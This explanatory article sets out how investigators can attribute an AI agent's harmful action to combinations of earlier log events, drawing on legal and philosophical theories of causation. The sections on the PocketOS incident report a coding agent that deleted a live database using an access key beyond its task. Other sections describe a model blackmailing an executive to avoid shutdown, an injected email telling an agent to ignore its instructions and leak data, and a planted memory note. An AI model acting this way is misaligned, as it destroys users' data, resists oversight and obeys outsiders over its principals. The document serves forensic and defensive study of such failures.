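# Attributing an AI agent's harmful action to combinations of earlier events

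## The record of an agent's run and the question an investigator asks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, querying databases and sending email. Sometimes one of these actions does harm, as when the agent wipes a disk that nobody told it to touch or sends private data to a stranger. Investigators usually have a log of what the agent read and did before the harmful action, and they want to know which parts of the log led to it. Researchers call this attribution.

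Finding the cause of a harmful action is hard because it isn't always a single entry in the log. A standing instruction, a stored memory and a tool's output may each be harmless alone and lead to the action only in combination, and they may be far apart in the log. Knowing what input the model has when it acts helps explain how this can happen.

### The loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Ordinary software around the model, called the "harness", assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt and generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until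 the model generates a message to the user instead of a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Codex sends every request afresh, with no memory on the server of the one before. Whatever the model is to know at step 90 about step 3 therefore has to be in the material it receives at step 90. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, put this into symbols. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and produces an action *a*ₜ, which depends on the history

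*H*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ).

Observations include the user's request, tool results and retrieved memories. Actions include tool calls and the model's written reasoning, so the model can read its earlier reasoning as part of the history. The action *a*ₜ can depend only on the history *H*ₜ, the model's fixed parameters and chance in generating text. Unlike someone investigating a human act, an investigator can therefore remove an entry from the history, give the edited version to the same model and see whether the action is still likely.

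Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the harness compacts it, replacing the old history with a much shorter list of items. Bolin explains that this list includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation so far. A person reading the log cannot decipher that item. An instruction from step 1 can therefore still affect the model at step 120, after its wording has dropped out of the prompt. Deleting the instruction from the log would then not test its effect unless the investigator also redid the compaction without it.

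A trajectory is the ordered record of one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares it to the execution trace that a programmer inspects when ordinary software fails, and says each step contains the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action it actually took, and the environment's response. The target action is the harmful action that the investigator wants to explain. An event is one unit of the trajectory to which the investigator may assign responsibility, such as a message, a stored memory or a tool call with its result. The boundaries between events are partly a matter of choice. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call and its result as one event because together they form one exchange with the environment, while Qian and colleagues count them separately.

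### How long the records are

Trajectories are now so long that nobody would want to read many of them. An agent often takes more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project, and Huo and colleagues note that a long task can produce over 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent sessions, found that users made an average of more than nine requests per session, and that each request took the agent about eight steps and eleven tool calls. An average session therefore had roughly 70 steps and 100 tool calls. The busiest one per cent of sessions had 137 requests or more.

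Runs on larger projects are much longer. *WebCoder* (2026) measured 1,556 sessions in which an agent built web applications. The median session had 153 turns and about 364,000 tokens, equivalent to about three novels of English prose. A tenth of the sessions passed 903,000 tokens, and the longest reached 2.02 million. In *FrontierSmith* (2026), three commercial coding agents working on open-ended programming problems went past 100 turns and 3 million tokens, though the token count probably includes the same history many times because the harness keeps resending it.

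Because of the re-sending, the tokens that passed through the model in the median *WebCoder* session came to 23 times the length of the record. Caching, which lets the provider reuse computation from the previous call, brought this down to 3.8 times. But the cache works only as long as the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. If an investigator experiments by editing an entry near the start of the record, the model has to process nearly the whole record again.

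The runs on which researchers test attribution are much shorter. Chen and colleagues assembled 1,351 annotated trajectories from existing collections of agent tests. The average length ranges from about 7 to 22 events across the parts of their set, and the longest trajectory has 97. Good results on this set therefore show how a method performs on records perhaps a tenth as long as those an investigator of a serious incident might face.

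### Where the harm shows and where it starts

The explanation for a harmful action often lies in steps before the one that carries it out. The agent's reasoning goes back into the prompt, so a plan it writes at step 30 is in its prompt at every later step. By step 60, the harmful call may be the next item on that plan. Huo and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands the user's instruction in its first step. It then builds the wrong thing and shows no sign of trouble until it ends up in an infinite loop.

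An agent's memory can widen the gap further, because a note from an earlier conversation may enter the present one. In one run described by Chen and colleagues, an instruction stored in memory led an agent to disclose banking records after a series of tool operations. In another, a user built a pretext over several turns before giving the instruction that led the agent to someone's credentials.

In the same collection, the annotated main cause lies on average only 2.4 to 3.9 positions before the target action, depending on the subset, and the largest distance is 23. Most main causes are therefore fairly close to the action, but the annotation scheme weakens this evidence because it required exactly one main cause for every trajectory. Chen and colleagues chose that rule because they expected annotators to disagree more if they had to mark an unordered set of equal causes. Annotators could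 record other contributing events in "chains" attached to the main cause. Between a tenth and just under half of the unsafe runs, depending on the source, had chains that traced how a malicious influence spread, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a single trigger cannot adequately explain many unsafe behaviours. But a chain mostly records how one event led to another, so it does not show whether two events from different places each supplied something the action needed.

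A customer-service example from Qian and colleagues comes closer to that. A customer asks about a delayed shipment, and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. Its memory contains a record of earlier refunds that earned high satisfaction scores. The refund depended on both the question and the memory. Without the memory, the agent would ordinarily have given a status update, and without the question, it would have had no request to act on.

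### The PocketOS deletion

Real incidents are similar, but leave more details unresolved. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the data, using an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account, as Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database.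 Guardrails fix that*. Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, whereas a deletion through the company's website could have been undone for 48 hours. The volume held the live data and, according to Crane, its backups too, so the newest copy he could reach was three months old. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, writes that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the data was recovered 30 minutes after they got in touch. Railway kept further backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the old interface had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

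The target action here is the call that deleted the volume. The credential mismatch and the discovery of the key are events in the trajectory, and it is hard to see how the agent would have made that call without both. The location of the backups made the loss much worse, but nothing suggests that the agent took it into account, and the agent later said that it had not read Railway's documentation before acting. An investigator can weigh the mismatch and the key by analyzing the trajectory, but has to find the location of the backups and the missing 48-hour delay by other means, because the agent read nothing about either.

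When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as understanding, because a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and agents can tend to say what will appease the user. The statement might still be accurate. But an investigator can only find out whether the agent would have held back if, say, the key had not been accessible by changing the record and observing what the model does.

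### A small example with exact numbers

The PocketOS case has too many unknowns for anyone to check a method against it by hand. An invented case with three events is more useful for that. A company's support agent works through customer tickets, and late in a long run it emails a table of customer records to an outside address. Three earlier events are under suspicion:

- Event A, at step 1, is a standing instruction to finish tickets without asking for confirmation.
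- Event B, at step 40, is a note in the agent's memory saying that the address belongs to an approved partner.
- Event C, at step 120, is a tool result saying the same.

The agent sends the table exactly when A is present along with B, C, or both. Without A, it would stop and ask a staff member. If B and C were both missing, it would have no reason to treat the address as safe.

For any subset *S* of the three events, the value function *v*(*S*) is the probability of the target action when the trajectory contains the events in *S*, lacks the others, and is otherwise unchanged. Deciding what should replace a missing event is hard with real agents, but this example doesn't require an answer. An actual model would have values such as 0.03 or 0.85. The example uses only 0 and 1 so that later calculations are exact.

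| Events kept, *S* | *v*(*S*) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | The agent has no reason to trust the address, and would ask first |
| A | 0 | It need not ask, but has no reason to trust the address |
| B | 0 | It trusts the address, but asks first |
| C | 0 | It trusts the address, but asks first |
| A, B | 1 | It sends the table |
| A, C | 1 | It sends the table |
| B, C | 0 | It has two reasons to trust the address, but still asks first |
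| A, B, C | 1 | It sends the table, as in the recorded run |

Only the last row describes what happened. An investigator would have to construct and test the histories in the other seven. Each additional event doubles the number of rows, so a table for the 153 turns of the median *WebCoder* session would have about 10⁴⁶ rows.

An investigator might want to learn from such a table which events mattered and which combinations of events mattered. All three events mattered, because each one turns a 0 into a 1 when added to some row. The combinations that mattered were A with B and A with C, while B with C had no effect.

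A list of the events that mattered does not answer both questions. Suppose the agent sent the table only if the standing instruction, the memory note and the tool result were all present. The list would still be A, B and C. But deleting the false memory note would now prevent the leak, whereas in the original example it prevents nothing, because A and C are still enough. An operator who had only the list in the original example might delete the note and assume the problem was fixed. The agent would then send the table again the next time the tool returned the same result.

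## What it means for several events to cause an action together

Deleting the false memory note may or may not stop the customer table from leaking, depending on how the note combines with the other events. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied such combinations, mostly through cases about fires, poisonings and thrown rocks. Four of the patterns they describe can also occur in an agent's trajectory.

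### Four patterns

Two events are jointly necessary when the action would not happen if either were missing. Suppose the support agent had its standing instruction (A) and the memory note (B) but never received the tool result (C). It would send the table, but it would not do so if either A or B were also missing. The credential mismatch and the access key in the PocketOS deletion probably combined in this way.

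Two events are redundant when either would have been enough without the other. When A is present, B and C are redundant, because each confirms the address and deleting one leaves the other. Wright and Puppe (2016) call this duplicative causation in *Causation*, a survey of the concept in law and philosophy. Their example is two fires that merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone.

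In pre-emption, one event causes the action and so prevents another event from causing it. Suppose the support agent looks up an address in a partner directory only when its memory has no note about it. The directory contains the same false information as the note, but the agent finds the note, skips the lookup and sends the table. Without the note, the directory entry would have led to the same email, but it played no part in this one and does not appear in the log.

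In cancellation, one event would have prevented the action, but another event removed its effect. Suppose a rule at step 5 forbids sending customer records outside the company, a message at step 70 exempts partners from the rule, and the agent then sends a table of customer records to a partner. If an investigator deletes only the exemption, the agent refuses to send the table. If the investigator deletes both the rule and the exemption, the agent still sends it, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

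### The but-for test

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the three-event example, removing A changes *v* from 1 to 0, while removing B or C alone leaves it at 1. The test therefore counts only A as a cause and leaves out B and C, the agent's two reasons to trust the address.

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, he called the but-for relation "causal dependence" and counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of such dependences connects them, even if the second doesn't depend directly on the first. This helps with some cases of pre-emption. Suppose the agent reads the note and writes "approved according to memory" in its reasoning, a line it would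 not have written without the note. The email depends on that line, because by then the agent has passed the point at which it would have checked the directory. The note is therefore a cause of the email, and the directory entry is not.

Chains of dependence don't help when events are redundant. In the three-event example, the email doesn't depend on anything the note led the agent to write, because the tool result would have been enough anyway. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people have no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that nearly everyone else has a firm opinion, which is that each of the duplicates is a cause.

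Chains can also give strange results when an event prompts a response that cancels its effect. If a staff member wrote the exemption only because the rule was in the way, the exemption depends on the rule and the email depends on the exemption. The rule against sending records then counts as a cause of sending them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a hiker ducks a falling boulder and walks on, so the boulder seems to cause the hiker to keep walking. Lewis accepted this conclusion and thought it sounds wrong only because people confuse the general effects of boulders with the effect of this one.

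### The NESS test

Legal scholars dealt with redundancy differently. In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) developed an idea of the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event passes if it belongs to a set of actual events that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without it. The set {A, B} is sufficient for the email and {A} is not, so B is a cause. C is a cause because {A, C} is also sufficient. A is a cause because neither B nor C is sufficient without it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that Wright calls this "weak" necessity because an event can pass even if another sufficient set was also present.

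The test also covers events that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. Wright and Puppe give the example of three people who vote for a proposal that needs two votes. Similarly, an agent might trust an address once any two of three sources confirm it. If all three confirm it, each confirmation is a cause under NESS, even though the agent would still trust the address if any one were removed.

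The main objection to NESS is that it doesn't define "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, so Claire's poisoning the tea would count as a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect. But Halpern asks where such additions would end, since the set would also need to include that she wasn't immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

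Part of this difficulty disappears with an AI agent, because an investigator can test sufficiency by experiment. A set *S* is sufficient if the agent takes the action when the trajectory contains *S* and lacks the other suspected events. The action also depends on the model, its tools and the rest of the trajectory, but the investigator leaves these unchanged. The test works less well for pre-emption, where the investigator also has to know which lookups the agent would have made.

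### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to remove the ambiguity by defining causes within an explicit model. The model consists of variables and "structural equations", which state how each variable depends on the others. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the example needs only one equation:

email = min(A, max(B, C)).

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, both times under the title *Causes and Explanations*. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) calls these versions "original" and "updated" and adds a third, the "modified" definition. In all three, the cause and the outcome must both have occurred, and the cause must include nothing superfluous. They differ in which hypothetical situations can be used to show that the outcome depends on the cause.

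The original definition lets one change other variables before applying the but-for test. Removing C makes the email depend on B, so B is a cause. As a safeguard, the outcome must still occur in the changed situation as long as the candidate cause is present, even if one restores other variables to their actual values. The updated definition also requires the outcome to occur if one makes only some of the changes. Halpern shows why this is needed with an example in which one person loads a second person's gun, the second never fires, and a third shoots a prisoner dead. The original definition wrongly counts the loader as a cause because it considers a situation in which the second person fires and the third doesn't. In the support-agent example, like NESS, both definitions count A, B and C as causes.

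The modified definition is stricter because it allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Removing B while leaving C in place doesn't stop the email, so B alone is not a cause. Removing both stops it, but removing either one alone doesn't, so "B and C" is a single joint cause. A is a cause by itself.

This result gives the operator in the example the missing information. If the email had required all three events, the modified definition would give three separate causes. The original and updated definitions list A, B and C in both cases. Wright and Puppe object that combining redundant events into one cause would also allow irrelevant events to be added, and that it hides the difference between redundancy and pre-emption. The requirement that a cause include nothing superfluous excludes the irrelevant events, but distinguishing redundancy from pre-emption requires a more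 detailed model.

### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. An event that isn't a cause under the original definition has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes has responsibility 1.

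In the example, the email already depends on A, so *k* = 0 and A's responsibility is 1. It depends on B only once C is removed, so *k* = 1 and B's responsibility is 1/2. The same holds for C, with B removed.

| Definition | A (instruction) | B (memory note) | C (tool result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS test | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, original and updated | cause | cause | cause |
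| Halpern–Pearl, modified | cause | part of joint cause "B and C" | part of joint cause "B and C" |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of the outcome, as Shapley values (a kind of score explained later) would be. They can also make a decisive group of events look harmless. If nine documents contained the same false assurance, each would have a responsibility of only 1/9, even though the leak required at least one of them.

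Responsibility scores also don't show which events worked together. Suppose an agent acts when it has both a motive and a means. Either of two messages supplies the motive, and either of two files supplies the means. All four events have responsibility 1/2. Suppose instead that each message works only with its own file. All four events still have responsibility 1/2, even though only two message-and-file pairs can now produce the action instead of four. Halpern calls the formula naive and considers alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ or a version that gives some variables more weight than others. None of these would distinguish the two cases, because the events have symmetrical roles in both.

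### Sets that produce the action and sets that prevent it

An investigator can keep track of combinations by listing two kinds of sets of events. A minimal sufficient set produces the action, but no proper subset of it does. In the example, these sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Removing a minimal preventing set from the full trajectory stops the action, but removing only part of the set doesn't. These sets are {A} and {B, C}, which are also the causes under the modified definition. Minimal preventing sets always match those causes when the model contains only the suspected events and the action, as it does here, and the only possible change to an event is to remove it.

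The sufficient sets show how the harm could arise, and the preventing sets show what to change. In the example, the operator can prevent the email by withdrawing the instruction or by correcting both the note and the tool's data. If the email had required all three events, {A, B, C} would be the only minimal sufficient set, and the preventing sets would be {A}, {B} and {C}.

The list of minimal sufficient sets and the list of minimal preventing sets determine each other as long as adding events never makes the agent less likely to act. A removal then stops the action exactly when it takes at least one event out of every sufficient set. But the lists can differ greatly in length. Suppose an action has ten requirements, and each has its own pair of events, either of which meets it. Any choice of one event per requirement is enough, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets. There are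 only ten minimal preventing sets, one for each pair. An investigator who mainly wants to prevent a recurrence may therefore have far fewer sets to find. Methods of searching for these sets come later, with the controlled tests.

This link fails when one event cancels another's effect. In the case of the rule and the exemption, the agent emails the table when both are absent, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. But removing only the exemption prevents the email, because the rule then applies. The usual shortcut of deleting a large batch of events and looking closer only if the agent's behaviour changes would miss the exemption's effect if the batch included both events. The exemption passes the NESS test as stated above, because {rule, exemption} is sufficient and {rule} is not. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* describes a related way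 for things to contribute, through the failure of a process that would have prevented the result.

### Choosing a model and deciding what is normal

The definitions differ most on pre-emption, and some of their results depend on the model. In the directory case, neither the note nor the directory entry is a but-for cause, because the agent would have used the entry if the note had been missing. A model with variables only for the note, the entry and the email has the same structure as a model of redundancy. In that model, the note and the entry are both causes under the original definition, and together they form one joint cause under the modified definition. If the investigator adds a variable for whether the agent reads the entry, the note is the only cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. Halpern obtains the same result for two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle.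 Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have hit if hers had missed. Suzy's throw alone is the cause once the model includes whose rock hit the bottle.

The note's degree of responsibility then depends on which imagined situations are acceptable. It is 1 if we may imagine that the note is missing and the agent fails to look up the entry, even though the entry is still in the directory. Otherwise it is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the corresponding situation for the children, in which Billy throws accurately but misses, may be unreasonable. Deleting the note from a finished log produces this kind of situation for the agent, because the edited log contains neither the note nor a lookup. If the investigator instead deletes the note and reruns the agent from that point, the agent looks in the directory and sends the table anyway. Both experiments are legitimate, but only the second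 shows whether deleting the note would have prevented the leak.

A model also has to specify what else could have happened. Halpern considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the original definition, the smaller one is a cause too if the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 100 or nothing. The choice of alternatives can likewise change which events count as causes of an agent's action whenever an investigator could weaken an instruction instead of deleting it.

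Halpern sees this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people can argue openly about which model better describes the situation. That seems right for an incident involving several companies, where the AI developer and the operator of a tool may each want to leave their own part out of the causal model. But more detailed models are harder to analyze. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large model.

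Besides a model, some of these definitions need a notion of what is normal. The leak would not have happened if someone had sent the agent a warning at step 90, but it would be odd to treat every unsent warning as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of plants that die while their owner is away. Neither the gardener nor the Queen watered them, but people blame only the gardener, who was supposed to. Some philosophers therefore give more weight to departures from what is normal. On this view, a missing warning would count as a cause if company policy required one. Blanchard and Schaffer, whose work the encyclopedia describes, doubt that any single notion of normality can give clear verdicts, and argue that better models would resolve many of the problem cases. The issue matters less for the table of an agent's responses, which covers only events that occurred,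 but it returns when someone asks which safeguards were missing.

### When the agent acts by chance

All these definitions assume that the same events always lead to the same action. A language model usually generates words partly at random, so an agent may send the table in 85 runs out of 100 from the same history. If removing an event lowered that number to 40, the but-for test would have no yes-or-no answer about whether the action depended on the event.

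Lewis later allowed for chance by saying that an outcome depends on an event if the outcome would have been much less likely without the event. This fits the value function, since *v* is already a probability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some causes lower the chance of their effects, and some events raise it without being causes. A reminder to check addresses in the directory might reduce the chance of a leak from 0.6 to 0.1, but it could still cause a leak if the agent follows it, finds the false entry and sends the table as a result. If the agent consults the directory in only some runs, the false entry raises the chance of a leak as assessed before the run, even though it plays no part in a run where the agent relies on its memory.

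Halpern keeps the equations deterministic and puts chance into a background variable. For an agent, this variable could stand for the random numbers the software draws to pick the model's words. Each draw determines what the agent would do with every edited history, so one can calculate an event's responsibility for each draw and average the results. Chockler and Halpern call such an average the degree of blame, though they usually base the probabilities on what a person knew before acting. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) also extends Halpern and Pearl's definition of causes to probabilistic models, and the encyclopedia mentions a further extension by Fenton-Glynn (2017).

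Suppose the support agent behaves as in the original table in 80 per cent of draws and requires both assurances in the other 20 per cent. B then has responsibility 1/2 in the first group and 1 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.6. The agent would send the table with probability 0.8 given {A, B} or {A, C}, and 1 given all three events.

A different agent could have the same probabilities. Suppose it accepts either assurance in 60 per cent of draws, only the memory note in 20 per cent and only the tool result in the remaining 20 per cent. B's average responsibility is then 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. So a complete and exact table of probabilities doesn't determine the average, because it doesn't show what the agent would have done with a different history and the same draw.

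An investigator can avoid the background variable by working with sets of events and choosing probability thresholds. If "produces the action" means a probability of at least 0.75, the minimal sufficient sets for both agents are {A, B} and {A, C}. If it means at least 0.9, the only minimal sufficient set is {A, B, C}. Prevention needs a separate, much lower threshold, because deleting B brings the probability below 0.9 but the agent would still leak the table four times out of five.

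## What counts as an event, and what it means to take one away

The table for the support agent gives a value for a history without the memory note, but it doesn't show how to construct that history. With a real agent, an investigator has to decide how much text belongs to the note, what to replace it with, whether the agent may act again afterwards, and what to measure at the end. Different decisions can give the note a score of 0 or 1, and both scores can be correct because they may answer different questions.

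### Where one event ends and the next begins

Chen and colleagues merge a tool call and its result into one event and Qian and colleagues separate them, but other methods leave such choices to the user. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) traces each step of a model's written reasoning back to earlier steps and lets the user decide what counts as a step. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions among the parts of a long input, which can be words, sentences or whole documents.

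Moving the boundary between two events can change the scores of events elsewhere in the record. Suppose the tool result C contains two entries, C₁ and C₂, and each lists the address as belonging to an approved partner. The investigator could treat them as one event or two, or merge the whole result with the memory note. The table below compares Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility with two other scores. The leave-one-out score is the fall in *v* when the investigator removes one event and keeps the others. The Shapley value, which the next section explains, is an event's average contribution to *v* over all orders in which the events could be added.

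| Events in the analysis | Leave-one-out score of B | Responsibility of B | Shapley value of B | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and B merged with C | 1 (merged event) | 1 (merged event) | 1/2 (merged event) | 1/2 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A, B, C₁, C₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 3/4 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows, but splitting the tool result halves the memory note's Shapley value, even though the note itself is unchanged. If one company ran the memory and another ran the tool, the memory company would have a reason to ask for the split. A's Shapley value rises because A completes a sufficient set in every order except those where it comes first, and it comes first less often when there are more events.

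Merging events can also hide an interaction between them. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". If each word is an event, "never" and "fails" interact strongly, because removing "never" turns the sentence into a complaint. Treating the whole sentence as one event shows only that it has a positive effect. An investigator who merges a tool call with its result likewise can't find out whether the two interacted.

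Testing very small events takes a lot of computation, because a long session has a few hundred turns but hundreds of thousands of tokens. Qian and colleagues therefore score whole messages and tool results first, and then score the sentences inside the highest-ranking ones. In one of their runs, an agent read an email containing a command to ignore the agent's instructions and send private address data to an outsider. The first pass picked out the tool result that held the email, and the second picked out the command. This saves work, but it skips the sentences in any event that scores low in the first pass, as redundant events often do.

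For an operator who wants to know what to fix, an event should be something that someone could have withdrawn or corrected separately, such as an instruction, a note or a database entry. Sentences are a better unit for finding which part of a long document influenced the agent.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

The most common way to remove an event is to delete it. Chen, Qian, Wei and their colleagues all cut out the text and join what remains. Kang and colleagues replace the text with a mask token, a symbol that marks a gap. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite the text instead. Their system checks whether a tool call follows from the user's request or from something an outsider planted in a tool's output, so it rewrites tool outputs to keep their information but sound less like commands. For instance, an order to send a report becomes a remark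 that the text calls for sending it.

Any of these edits can produce a history that the agent would never encounter in practice. If the investigator deletes the tool result at step 120 but keeps the agent's next line, "the registry confirms the address", the agent appears to have invented a registry. A mask token may look so odd to a model that the model reacts to the gap. How odd it looks depends on the harness. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to save space, in which the software keeps old tool calls but replaces their outputs with a short notice that the content is gone. An agent running under such software regularly sees masked results.

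Replacement text has its own effect on the agent. In the support-agent example, deleting the memory note leaves *v* at 1, because the tool result still confirms the address. Suppose the investigator instead replaces the note with "nobody has checked this address". The agent now has two conflicting sources and might well stop and ask. If it did, the note's leave-one-out score would be 1 instead of 0, mostly because of the doubt the investigator introduced.

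Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that the effect of an edit depends heavily on whether it is plausible. In their test scenario, a model acting as a company's AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The model sometimes blackmails him. The researchers inserted sentences into its reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model or context changed the blackmail rate very little. When the researchers instead let the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely.

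This result concerns a model's own reasoning, where "plausible" means something the model could have written at that point. For a message from outside, the closest equivalent is text that the user or tool might really have sent. *Thought Branches* gives a reason to distrust small effects from edits that don't fit the surrounding text, since a model may ignore or correct them.

Deletion tests whether the agent needed the event at all. Masking is useful for ranking many parts of a document without disturbing its layout. A neutral rewrite helps show whether the agent acted on an event's information or on its wording as a command. *ExpGuard* (2026), a system that protects agents from corrupted memories, starts the agent twice from the same saved state, once with the original memory and once with a neutralised version, and compares what happens. To find out whether correcting a false note would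 have prevented the leak, the operator should replace it with the corrected note.

### Re-scoring and re-running

After editing the history, the investigator can re-score the recorded action or re-run the agent. Re-scoring means keeping everything else as recorded and measuring how probable the recorded action now is. It takes little compute because the model only reads the text and computes probabilities, without writing anything. Wei and colleagues call what it measures "local causality", and their basic method needs about one reading per unit. Re-running means letting the agent act again from the edited point many times. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence they tested.

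The two can disagree completely when the agent has repeated something in its own words. Suppose that at step 60 the support agent writes in its reasoning, "I should finish tickets without asking for confirmation" (line R). If the investigator deletes only the standing instruction A and re-scores, the email is as likely as before because R is still there. Deleting only R changes nothing either, because A is still there. *v* drops to 0 only when both are deleted, so A and R look redundant, like the memory note and the tool result.

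But the agent wrote R only because of A. If the investigator deletes A and re-runs the agent from step 1, the agent never writes R, and it stops to ask before sending the table. Re-scoring therefore gives A an effect of 0, while re-running from step 1 gives it an effect of 1. The result also depends on where the re-run starts, since starting from step 61 would leave R in place and again show no effect.

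Searching the log for repeated phrases doesn't solve this, because an event can influence later reasoning without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so no single sentence accounted for the hint's influence.

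*CausalArmor* (2026), a defence against commands hidden in tool outputs, deals with this by masking the agent's later reasoning as well as the suspicious output. When the reasoning was left unmasked, the share of successful attacks rose sixfold, from 0.29 to 1.75 per cent.

Chen and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Leave-one-out re-scoring ranked the main cause of an unsafe action first in 85 per cent of cases when it came immediately before the action, but in only 37 per cent when other steps came in between. Those steps may have repeated or passed on the cause's content. They may also just have given the method more wrong candidates to choose from, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

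He et al. point out that when an agent is re-run, the two runs drift apart for harmless reasons, such as doing two lookups in a different order, and these differences build up. Their system therefore keeps the agent's past actions exactly as recorded, changes only the tool outputs, and asks the model for its next action. This prevents drift, but it also keeps any earlier reasoning in which the agent had already adopted the planted command.

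Another problem is that the agent may write the deleted content again. Macar and colleagues measured how many times they had to remove a sentence's content before it stopped reappearing. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation were gone after about one to four removals, and removing them made almost no difference to the outcome. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had larger effects once their content no longer came back. Re-running the agent after only one deletion had made all kinds of sentences look about equally important.

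Re-scoring shows which texts in the model's context supported the action when it acted. To learn whether removing an instruction at step 1 would have prevented the harm, the investigator has to re-run the agent from step 1.

### When only a summary remains

Compaction makes this harder, because the original text may be gone by the time the agent acts. Suppose the harness compacts the support agent's history at step 80 into a summary that includes the instruction to finish tickets without asking and the memory note that the address belongs to a partner. At step 120, the prompt contains this summary and the tool result. Deleting the summary prevents the email, but deleting the tool result does not. Because the summary combines the instruction and the memory note into a single event, testing either one alone requires redoing the compaction at step 80 without it.

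A summary can also change how events combine. If the summary had kept the instruction but dropped the memory note, the email would have depended on the tool result, which had previously been redundant.

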